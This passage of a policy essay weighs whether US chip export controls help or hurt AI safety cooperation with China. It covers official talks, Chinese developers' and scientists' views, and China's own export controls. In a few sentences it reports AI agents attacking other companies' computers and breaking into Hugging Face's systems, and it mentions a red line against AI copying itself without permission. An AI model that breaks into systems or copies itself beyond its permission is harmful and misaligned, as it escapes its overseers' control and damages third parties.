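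*alesziegler's quick takes*, a series of short posts by a pseudonymous writer on an effective altruism forum, makes the opposite case. The writer wants an immediate international pause if superintelligence may be near, and thinks hostile steps in AI make a pause harder to agree. In the writer's view, China will not permanently accept weaker AI than America's, because its government teaches that foreign powers humiliated the country for a century when it was technologically backward. A pause would therefore require America to stop and let China catch up, and the larger America's lead, the more it would be giving up. The writer suggests that this may be why the Cold War nuclear treaties came only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. That roughly fits the first limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, but America and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, when America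 was still far ahead.

Both arguments can be right at once. Let M be the value to China of a limit that both countries keep, C its value if China keeps it and America cheats, and R the value of continuing to race. If China thinks America will keep its word with probability p, it should accept the limit when:

p × M + (1 − p) × C > R, so p > (R − C) / (M − C)

Suppose M is 10, C is 0 and R is 6. China then accepts a deal if it thinks the probability of American compliance, p, is more than 60 percent. The leverage argument is that chip controls lower this threshold. If they reduce R to 4, China accepts when p is above 40 percent. But the controls may also reduce p. If p falls from 65 percent to 50, China still accepts, but if it falls to 35, China rejects a deal it would have accepted without the controls. The dispute is about which effect is larger, and nobody knows the real numbers. The same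 condition applies to the United States, whose R rises as its lead grows.

Leverage also works only if the other side believes the pressure will end when it agrees. American officials have given no end point for the controls and have not publicly offered to lift them in return for limits on Chinese AI. In 2025 they did use chips to bargain, but for rare earths.

### Zilan Qian and the reply to her

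Zilan Qian, a programme associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, objects to the way safety researchers talk about the controls. Her essay *Bridge or Border*, about science in general, argued against forcing scientists to choose between the United States and China. Her post "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'" applied a similar concern to AI. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply by an American who works on the controls, sets out Qian's case and disputes it.

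Qian described AI researchers who told Chinese nationals about their work on export controls, or assumed that the Chinese person supported the controls. She asked why people would "so naturally think" that someone from China would help with such research. She also cited a Chinese saying, "your butt decides your head", which means that people's opinions depend on where they sit.

According to the reply, Qian's central claim was that export controls are not AI safety, and that Americans who confuse the two damage the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere. They offend the people they want to work with, which makes it harder to interest those people in other safety problems. If China feels attacked, it will also be less willing to take safety advice from the attacker. The Chinese language probably makes the problem worse, since *anquan* covers both safety and national security.

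The reply agrees that the researchers were foolish and explains their mistake. They reasoned that everyone wants to reduce the risk of human extinction, that the spread of powerful AI increases it, and that export controls slow the spread, so everyone should support the controls. This reasoning leaves out who gets to keep the technology. People can agree that only a few should control powerful AI and still disagree about who those few should be. The controls create winners, who have chips, and losers, who don't, and Americans tend to assume that they should be among the winners. According to the reply, none of this makes the controls less useful for safety.

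This logic is sound. Closing a polluting factory reduces pollution even though its workers lose their jobs, and nobody would expect the workers to help plan the closure. But the reply mostly assumes that the controls reduce the risk, and whether they do is the harder question. Its author also wants "AI safety" to include harm that users do deliberately, such as human rights abuses. This makes the label easier to justify in English but harder to defend to a Chinese official, who would take it to mean that China's government is one of the dangers.

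The author ranks controls combined with engagement first, controls alone second and engagement alone last, and compares the combination to nuclear policy, in which governments prevent the spread of weapons while cooperating on reactor safety and waste. The comparison leaves out what countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty were promised in return, which was access to civilian nuclear technology and eventual disarmament by the nuclear powers. China has signed no comparable agreement on chips, and nobody has offered it such terms.

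The reply does make a concession on policy, as its author thinks that keeping China from developing leading models hampers engagement unnecessarily when current models seem far from dangerous. The author would stop all chip sales but give Chinese companies broad access to rented computing power, monitored for dangerous uses. The US government did almost the reverse in 2026, when it licensed sales of the H200 and restricted renting. The author's view of the danger is also hard to defend after that summer, when OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' computers.

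The two writers end up agreeing that Americans should not expect Chinese colleagues to welcome the controls. They still disagree about the name and about how much the controls harm other safety work. The official talks provide some evidence about that harm.

### Geneva, Lima and a long gap

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after two rounds of chip controls. The Americans said beforehand that their technology restrictions were not up for negotiation. According to China's own account, it complained at the meeting about American restrictions and "suppression" in AI. The American side raised China's misuse of AI. The two governments issued no joint statement.

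*Export Controls Are AI Safety* expresses hope that engagement with China can survive the chip controls because different people usually handle the two. But Tarun Chhabra, one of the two leaders of the American delegation at the Geneva talks, had also worked on the controls.

Six months later, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. China made this AI safety commitment with a government that had twice restricted its access to chips, even though Xi was still complaining about the restrictions. This counts against the claim that Beijing treats every safety proposal as another restriction. But neither side had to give up much, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine decide on nuclear war and neither can check what the other does. The agreement is also not evidence that the chip controls gave the United States leverage, because it did not publicly offer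 to relax them in return and soon tightened them again.

More than two years passed between the Geneva talks and the next official dialogue on AI. Politics in Washington probably explains much of the gap. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay by Yaqi Li, reports that the United States declined to sign a declaration on AI at a Paris summit three weeks after President Trump took office, and that the US AI Safety Institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025. An administration with so little interest in AI safety was unlikely to seek talks about it with China, whatever its chip policy. No AI talks followed that year even after it allowed sales of the H20 in July.

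Unofficial contacts continued throughout. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of AI discussions since 2019 and produced a shared glossary, last updated in January 2026. Leading scientists from both countries have met five times since October 2023, and in Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, such as copying itself without permission. Several Chinese institutions launched a national AI safety network in February 2025, a month after the diffusion rule. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the network as China's self-declared counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

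Li concludes that research cooperation grew while official cooperation collapsed. The Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian is less optimistic, writing in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet, and that some have reason to worry about later travel. Both can be right, since a few well-funded dialogues can grow while ordinary academic exchange declines. The controls did not end contact between safety researchers, but Li admits that these dialogues have little influence on policy in Washington.

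### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and at each meeting they agreed on something about AI while the dispute over chips continued.

| Meeting | Chip policy at the time | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | H200 sales licensed; most other controls in force | Agreement to start government talks |
| Washington, September | The same, with a growing dispute over distillation | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
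| Shenzhen, November | New licence rule for rented computing power, two days old | A reported agreement on "minimum guardrails" |

Washington took unfriendly steps toward China before the first meeting. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American sanctions on Chinese satellite companies and oil refineries in the preceding weeks, as well as the White House memorandum that accused Chinese entities of stealing American AI. The leaders still agreed to talks on AI. Specialists asked about the visit for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* counted export controls among the issues still open.

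In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest in talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand in AI, especially after Beijing had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. They expected Washington to tighten controls further, which they thought would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. This is a problem for the leverage argument, which depends on China believing that it is losing. But Chinese leaders may be more worried in private than state media coverage suggests, as several heads of Chinese AI companies seem to be.

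The first official AI dialogue under Trump took place in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), MOFCOM announced the dialogue along with progress on tariffs and on new councils for trade and investment. The announcement, as reported, did not mention chips. But MOFCOM also protests against each chip rule, so the same ministry was now involved in both subjects.

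Days later, the leaders agreed in Washington to make the dialogue regular and to set up the incident channel. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States had proposed an alert system beforehand, so China had again accepted an American safety proposal. The two governments still differed on the dialogue's name. The White House said both leaders had chosen the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

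In mid-November, neither government had yet publicly explained what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to discuss checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither topic.

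In September, Xiao had warned against new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. BIS issued its November rule two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, and the meeting still went ahead, with hand-holding and a brief hug, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed on guardrails, though these are unlikely to be binding international rules. On the same day, Xi called for the two countries to address AI risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

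Trump resisted common rules in Shenzhen even though the United States is ahead. Under the leverage argument, the country that is behind should be the one that needs persuading. His resistance fits alesziegler's point that a longer lead makes an equal deal harder for Washington to accept, but the lead may not be the reason, since he also opposes most AI regulation at home. The resistance in Shenzhen also means that nobody has yet tried to use the controls to get a joint slowdown, because the United States would first have to want one.

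### Taiwan and other causes

When China has broken off security talks with the United States, it has usually given Taiwan as the reason. In August 2022, two months before the first chip controls, it cancelled or suspended talks on military matters and climate after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting, it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It responded to the chip rules of 2022 to 2024 with protests, a trade complaint and limits on mineral exports, but did not break off talks over them.

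Taiwan may also help explain why the 2026 talks went relatively well. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, wrote in September that a White House review was holding up an arms package for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion, and that Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". Beijing had a strong reason to keep Trump friendly while the package was under review. The US and China also wanted to extend their trade truce, which was due to expire in January.

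The technology had become more frightening. Xiao points to the growing number of incidents with advanced models, and says that an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face's systems. In June the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. A government can want to talk about such dangers without trusting the other side or changing its chip policy.

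Distrust is only one reason the talks stay shallow. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that neither government has a single institution with the skill to test models, authority over national security and access to the top leadership. Xiao criticises Washington for seeking to discuss shared risks while it expands export controls and sanctions, and Beijing for asking for serious technical talks without publicly saying what it wants from them. Lifting the chip controls would not resolve Beijing's lack of a stated agenda.

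### Safety work "in parallel"

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, proposed in July that the US and China should hardly rely on each other. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer because this serves its own security, whatever the other does. They would exchange some information about new dangers and how to test for them, and treat any binding agreement as a bonus.

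Sheehan considers trust between the two powers "both unrealistic and unnecessary" at this point. American officials cannot take China's word that it is testing for a particular danger, but in a long technical conversation they can usually tell whether the Chinese side has thought seriously about it. That helps them predict what China will do. Without any contact, each government will assume that the other is ignoring safety to win. Sheehan would even share some techniques with an adversary. If a method made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he thinks America would probably want China to use it.

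He firmly believes the US should reject any Chinese offer to do more on safety in return for looser export controls, because a government that takes up safety as a half-hearted concession won't do it well. This is reasonable for research and testing, which depend on people wanting to find the problems. It is less convincing for a limit on training, which a government could comply with reluctantly as long as the other side could check.

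Sheehan favours dialogue but expects little from it. Xiao asks for slightly more, a "minimum level of mutual confidence", and thinks new restrictions just before a meeting put that at risk. The dialogue Sheehan has in mind could continue after another chip rule because it does not depend on goodwill. But it would not give either country a reason to slow down, and Sheehan accepts that it may not be enough if the technology becomes dangerous quickly.

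## Which Chinese voices read the controls differently?

Chinese commentators disagree about whether the controls have hurt China. The heads of several AI companies say they have, while Huawei's leaders say American pressure helped build a domestic chip industry. Some prominent scientists worry about losing control of AI, but the remedies they propose would apply to developers in any country.

### Developers who want more chips

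In July 2024, before DeepSeek was famous abroad, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese business news site that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were, according to ChinaTalk's translation of the interview, *Deepseek*. He also estimated that even the best Chinese developers needed twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because their models learned less from the same data.

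Together these make a fourfold disadvantage. In the simple model of a compute lead, this corresponds to an efficiency factor e of 1/4 and adds ln 4 / ln 4.5 years, or about 11 months, to the American lead. Liang's estimate is evidence against the idea that scarcity had made Chinese developers more efficient than American ones by 2024.

Liang seems to have been more confident about efficiency two years later, though no less worried about chips. In July 2026, minutes of a meeting between him and investors began to circulate. Zhang reported in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed them. According to the minutes, DeepSeek thought it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies but got comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. Part of that difference probably comes from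 arriving later, after published methods had reduced the computing power needed for the same results.

Liang reportedly attributed every difference between the United States and China in talent, models and applications to computing power. He blamed both the American restrictions and lower Chinese investment, so he now saw money as part of the problem. He said the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters (those used for each token), while the best Chinese models had tens of billions. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. It could not afford to train a model of the largest size even if it spent all its new funding, more than $7 billion, on computing power.

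A rough calculation suggests that he was counting more than one training run. If a developer trained such a model on 30 trillion tokens, the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (800 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

At 40 percent of peak speed, 20,000 H100s would finish the main training run in about seven months, which is slow but possible. But a developer also needs chips for experiments, further training afterward and serving customers.

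Liang gave other explanations at the same meeting, if the transcript partly translated by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, is genuine. He said DeepSeek's weakness in the later stages of training came mainly from a lack of high-quality labelled data, and that fixing this would take time rather than money or chips. He also thought China had far too many companies building large models, which spread its resources thin, while the United States had perhaps three. The controls cause neither problem, though spreading chips across many companies would matter less in a country that had plenty of them.

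Other developers describe what they give up when chips are scarce. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing summit on 10 January 2026 that America might have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Lin says that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of it into research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba's team used the vast majority of its own just to meet delivery requirements. Lin also saw an advantage in being poor, because poor companies have to design their algorithms and computer systems to work well together, while rich ones waste chips on models that turn out to be useless.

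Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, was less sure that chips were the main problem. Yao listed lithography machines and software among China's bottlenecks, but thought the core issue might be a shortage of people willing to take big risks on unproven ideas. Once others have shown that something works, Chinese teams can reproduce it quickly and with few chips. On this view, China might remain a follower even if Washington lifted every restriction.

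The complaints became more specific in November 2026, after BIS restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. "It sets everyone back in China," Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call on 18 November. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) also reported that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the next day that the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. These statements are better evidence than remarks at a conference, because investors can hold executives to them, though the rule also gives companies an excuse for slow growth.

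Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that data centres abroad supply about 30 percent of Chinese companies' AI computing power. If the companies lost all of that foreign supply and nothing else changed, the American lead in the simple model would grow by about three months (ln(1/0.7) / ln 4.5 years). Benjamin Ho, an analyst at the bank Maybank, thinks Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba can cope best with such a loss because they invested early in data centres at home. Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals.

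### Chipmakers who say the pressure helped

Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, thanked the United States in an interview for "enabling our country's semiconductor industry chain to truly grow", according to *Huawei chairman thanks the US for supercharging China's semiconductor industry* (Tom's Hardware). *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported the remark on 3 June. Xu was explaining how Huawei came up with a new chip design, which he said it would not have attempted unless Washington had forced it to.

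Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had been more modest a year earlier. *People's Daily* ran an interview with him on its front page on 10 June 2025, a month after BIS warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend chips. Asked about foreign pressure, he said it was useless to think about difficulties, according to ChinaTalk's translation. But he also said that the United States overstated Huawei's achievements and that the company was still a generation behind, *China Daily* reported. Ren had a reason to play down Huawei's progress, since American officials might tighten the controls if they thought the company was catching up.

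Liang and Xu can both be right because their companies have opposite interests in Nvidia's sales. Xu's remark is evidence that the controls helped a chipmaker, but not that they helped China build better AI models.

Other chipmakers don't necessarily credit the controls. Revenue at ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's leading memory manufacturer, was about seven times higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. In the *Global Times* article *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, Zhang (2026) presented such results as a sign that American controls and strong demand were speeding up self-sufficiency. ChangXin's chief executive, Cao Kanyu, instead cited greater production capacity and higher prices during a memory shortage.

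Liang agrees with the chipmakers to some extent. According to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026), he saw a historic opportunity to replace foreign chips with Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes, says that Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips. Liang said he was buying them mainly to support Chinese hardware. He thought the big internet companies needed them more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the minutes are accurate, Liang, the best-known Chinese critic of the chip shortage, told investors that his company could get around the controls.

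The minutes describe Huawei's newest large system as comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price, with production capacity as the main constraint. Ho's figures are consistent with that constraint. SMIC was running at 98 percent of capacity in November, and buyers such as DeepSeek had to wait more than a year for the latest chips.

Even commentators who regularly criticise Washington in *Global Times* now admit that the chip shortage matters. Xiang Ligang, who had accused Dario Amodei of contradicting himself, said on 30 November that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time" (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). He cited the cost of large training clusters and said the most advanced lithography machines were still a bottleneck. Ma Jihua, who had claimed in January 2025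 that Chinese operators no longer depended on American chips, said that companies intending to run their models on H200s would have to change their plans.

Both still expected China to do well. Ma thought a long halt in Nvidia's shipments would speed up China's move to domestic chips, and Xiang thought China could match or beat America at making practical AI cheap enough for wide use. Much of the disagreement between Chinese optimists and pessimists is therefore about what China needs. Domestic chips can already run many existing models, so someone who cares most about using AI has less reason to worry than someone like Liang, who wants to train the most advanced models.

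### Scientists who worry about losing control

Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, disputes a premise of the American safety case for chip controls. Many advocates of the controls assume that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence and won't slow down. In *Chinese AI*, an autumn 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tse said that Chinese companies and policymakers talk much less than Americans about when it will arrive. The Chinese government's AI plan of August 2025 covers science, industry, consumption, work, public administration and international cooperation, and according to Tse it never mentions superintelligence.

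Tse also argued that China's leaders take the dangers of AI seriously. The national emergency response plan, updated in February 2025, lists AI risks alongside natural disasters and threats to biological security. Tse took this as evidence that Beijing's concern goes beyond controlling what chatbots say.

This is a reasonable answer to people who think China doesn't care about safety, but it is less reassuring about what Chinese developers will build. Liang told investors that DeepSeek wanted its next model to help develop the one after it, which he called the fastest route to human-level AI. He saw no limit to the gains from making language models larger. According to ChinaTalk, nobody mentioned the dangers of such AI in the four-hour meeting. A company can also build a dangerous model without wanting to race, by following the leaders a few months behind.

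Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes three senior scientists who have spoken to Chinese audiences about the dangers of AI. One, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, a founder of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines with only rudimentary intelligence. He wants rigorous testing, and supervision of AI from research through to use. Another, Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should advance as fast as ability, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. His laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

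Someone can support testing, supervision and safety research, which apply to a model whoever built it, and still oppose the chip controls, which apply to a buyer because it is Chinese. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua makes a similar distinction when she warns against using safety to exclude others. An American advocate of the controls could answer that Washington can't supervise a Chinese laboratory but can block chip sales to it. That is a practical argument, and it doesn't give a Chinese scientist a reason to think the controls are fair.

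Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has come closer to accepting a limit on computing power. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. The pause would in effect have limited how much computation any developer could use for training. It would have applied to both American and Chinese companies, so his signature does not imply support for chip controls.

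The pause would also have done China little harm. Chinese developers were well behind GPT-4 in 2023 and could have spent the six months catching up. A common limit on training first restrains whoever is ahead, so Chinese support for one is stronger evidence of concern about AI if the limit is low enough to stop Chinese developers too. Huang has since emphasised defence more. In a 2025 interview he said that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who wants everyone to have the most advanced AI, would probably object to any limit that prevented this.

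### What Chinese authors can say, and what foreigners can read

Logogram points out that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the Communist Party's guidelines, and that some repeat a message they have been told to promote. They have more freedom where the leadership has no firm view yet. Their statements about AI risk are therefore more informative than those about chip controls, which the government has condemned since 2022. A Chinese scientist who thought the controls made the world safer would have good reason to keep quiet, so we can infer little from silence about how many hold that view.

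Complaints about chip shortages are easier to publish because they fit the official charge that the United States is holding China back. They fit less well with the claim that the controls are futile, but the authorities evidently tolerate both. Tse also says that technology companies and policymakers are more closely connected in China than in America, and suggests this may make views on policy more coherent. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that coherence reflects caution rather than agreement.

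Some statements are also meant for foreigners. Tse was speaking to an American podcast about an article in *Time* that urged the United States to take AI safety seriously. Logogram doubts that Chinese scientists' warnings are a show for the West, since most of those it cites were in Chinese, often in speeches to Chinese audiences. But it thinks some experts may talk about the danger mainly to look farsighted.

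Liang's remarks to investors may be more candid because he did not expect the public to read them. He was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, which is some evidence that the minutes are genuine. But he wanted the investors' money, so he had reason to present DeepSeek's problems as ones that money and Chinese chips could solve.

Foreign readers depend on what translators choose to publish. ChinaTalk cut the 40-page Chinese transcript of the January summit discussion by half. The Low Down called parts of the transcript of Liang's meeting "more sensitive" and published only selected questions and answers. In one of them, an investor asks how long China will take to overcome its shortage of computing power. The published answer covers talent supply and the number of Chinese developers but not chips, and readers of the English version can't tell whether Liang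 avoided the question or an editor removed his reply.

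## Does China restrict technology on security grounds too?

China also limits exports, citing security. It requires licences for minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, and in October 2026 it proposed controls on its own AI technology. American officials can therefore ask why China calls US licence requirements an overstretching of national security but treats its own as routine administration. The trade scholar Cui Fan, who has given one of the fullest Chinese answers, argues that China is responding to American measures with methods it learned from the United States, and that it uses them more sparingly.

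### From gallium to rare earths

In August 2023 China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in chips and military electronics, citing national security and interests. It later did the same for graphite, tungsten and tellurium. In December 2024, the day after the third round of American chip controls, it banned sales of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to American military users. It also said it would in principle refuse licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to anyone in the United States.

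Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, give China more power over other countries because it refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, MOFCOM began requiring licences to export seven of them. Two of these, dysprosium and terbium, are essential to the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* says exports to all countries slowed immediately. In mid-May, after BIS warned companies against using Huawei's chips, China stopped the exports entirely.

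On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM extended its export controls to five more rare earths and to battery and graphite materials. For the first time, it also claimed control over trade between other countries. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* explains that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to ship certain rare earth products from one foreign country to another. The requirement would apply if controlled Chinese materials made up at least 0.1 percent of a product's value, such as $1 of material in a $1,000 shipment of magnets. It would also apply to products that foreigners made with Chinese rare earth technology.

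Both tests for foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December, but after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that MOFCOM extended the suspension in November 2026, but only until 10 January 2027, while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal. The April 2025 licences remained in force throughout.

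MOFCOM also suspended the December 2024 limits on gallium and the other materials, most recently until 27 January 2027. The ban on sales to the American military stayed in place, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

### Limits on Chinese AI

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) adds that the limits might cover open-weight models and officials might make leaking a company's model technology an offence under the National Security Law.

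Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the advisory firm Trivium, explained the dilemma on the Trivium China Podcast. Companies around the world want cheap models that they can run themselves, and Chinese developers are almost the only suppliers. But nobody can withdraw a model once it is published, and criminals could use it to attack Chinese infrastructure. Schaefer also warned that MOFCOM approves exports slowly, and that Beijing might come to treat too much as a security matter, which Chinese officials accuse Washington of doing.

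The draft that MOFCOM and the science ministry published on 16 October was milder than the July reports had suggested. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. According to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), it would restrict exports of models with more than two trillion parameters, a limit that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exceeds with 2.8 trillion. But the draft exempts models already published, and developers who publish weights in future would get a licence almost automatically.

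Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, whereas BIS's June order on two Anthropic models had also covered access. China would require a licence only when the technology leaves the country, for example when a company installs a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad. Exporters had to register these transfers immediately, before the ministries settled the final rules. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to a state-linked account cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

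MOFCOM's reasons for the draft are closer to those of Western safety advocates than anything BIS has said about chips is. A ministry spokesperson said the controls were meant to ensure that AI always remains under human control. But the main example was misuse. The spokesperson said software that writes and alters malicious code by itself could endanger "the common security of humanity" if criminals or other hostile groups obtained it.

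The ministry thus accepts that a government may restrict exports to stop dangerous AI from spreading, as American advocates of chip controls do. It can still distinguish the two policies, because a tool for writing malicious code is dangerous in itself, while most buyers of AI chips use them harmlessly. But besides such tools, the Chinese draft would restrict techniques for designing stacked AI chips and flash memory, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

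Beijing may also be limiting travel by AI experts. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly out of fear that they would reveal secrets. The report relied on unnamed sources, so it is weaker evidence than the published rules on minerals.

### Cui Fan's account of autumn 2025

Cui is a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing and belongs to an expert group that advises MOFCOM. He set out his defence shortly after the October 2025 announcements, in a long post that Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* translates.

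In Cui's account, Beijing hoped for looser chip controls that summer. Washington had agreed in June to negotiate over export controls, probably for the first time, after years of calling them a security matter it could not discuss. The hope faded by August, when Representative John Moolenaar proposed letting China buy only chips slightly better than its own, while keeping its total computing power below 10 percent of America's. Cui writes that Beijing then put more emphasis on chip security and on shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition.

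The US and China then exchanged measures in quick succession. On 12 September, two days before trade talks in Madrid, the US added 23 Chinese companies to its Entity List. China opened two trade investigations the next day. The US listed 11 more Chinese entities just after the talks, and on 29 September BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Cui says this raised the number of restricted Chinese entities from about 1,100 to many thousands. On 8 October the US listed another 16 Chinese companies, and a day later China announced its rare earth measures. American officials said these were a surprise, but Cui thinks Washington should have expected them.

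He also defends the measures themselves. China's Export Control Law of 2020 and a regulation of December 2024 authorise them. The United States used each method first. It has claimed authority over some foreign-made products since 1959, and BIS issued its rule on companies at least half owned by listed ones ten days before China included its own version. China's April and October 2025 announcements on rare earths did not name the United States, so a civilian American buyer could apply for a licence like anyone else, while a Chinese buyer of advanced chips faced a presumption of denial.

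Cui defended the 2026 AI draft in similar terms. He told *Global Times* that the catalogue was lawful and routine, and would stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology.

### How well the defence holds up

The dates support Cui's claim that China was responding to the United States, but not his suggestion that American measures explain everything China did. A senior American official told the *Financial Times* that nobody could have written such complicated rules in two weeks. Cui agrees, and traces the preparations to 2019, when the Communist Party called for Chinese laws with more reach abroad. The American rule of 29 September probably explains why China acted in October, but China had wanted that legal reach for years.

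His chronology also favors Beijing over Washington. He lists the American restrictions of late May 2025 on chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics. He mentions China's halt in rare earth exports only indirectly, by referring to Washington's view that they were slow to resume. CSIS treats the halt as a major step and the American restrictions as a response to it.

The October measures also went further than the American rule that prompted them. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that to match them, Washington would have to require a licence for every sale anywhere of any chip made with American technology. He is right that China escalated. Cui disputes his remarks, and is right that Washington had already thought of something similar, since the diffusion rule had come fairly close to such a requirement.

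The claim that China's controls are not aimed at any country is true of the 2025 rare earth announcements but not of Chinese policy as a whole. The December 2024 notice names the United States. In August 2026, MOFCOM tightened controls on drone-related goods going to the United States, according to CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*. China also imposed controls on Japan in January 2026, and public data cited by CSIS suggest that rare earth shipments to Japan fell by 78 percent in the first two months.

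The April 2025 licence requirements applied to every country, so they disrupted supplies to countries that had no part in the tariff dispute. Equal treatment would help China against a complaint under the WTO's rule on discrimination, but not under its rule against export restrictions. In 2014, China lost a WTO case over earlier rare earth limits, which it had defended mainly as conservation. It would probably need to defend the new limits under the security exception that the United States uses for chips.

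### The two sets of controls compared

The figures for breadth in the table are Cui's, from October 2025.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Limit Chinese military power, surveillance and new weapons; keep American leadership | Protect national security and prevent proliferation; for AI, prevent misuse and keep humans in control |
| Breadth | More than 3,000 controlled items; about 1,100 mainland Chinese entities on the Entity List | Just over 900 controlled items; 82 foreign entities on the control list |
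| Effect on third countries | Rules on foreign-made chips and chipmaking machines, in force for years; rented computing power since November 2026 | Mineral licences affect buyers everywhere; rules on foreign-made goods suspended before they began |
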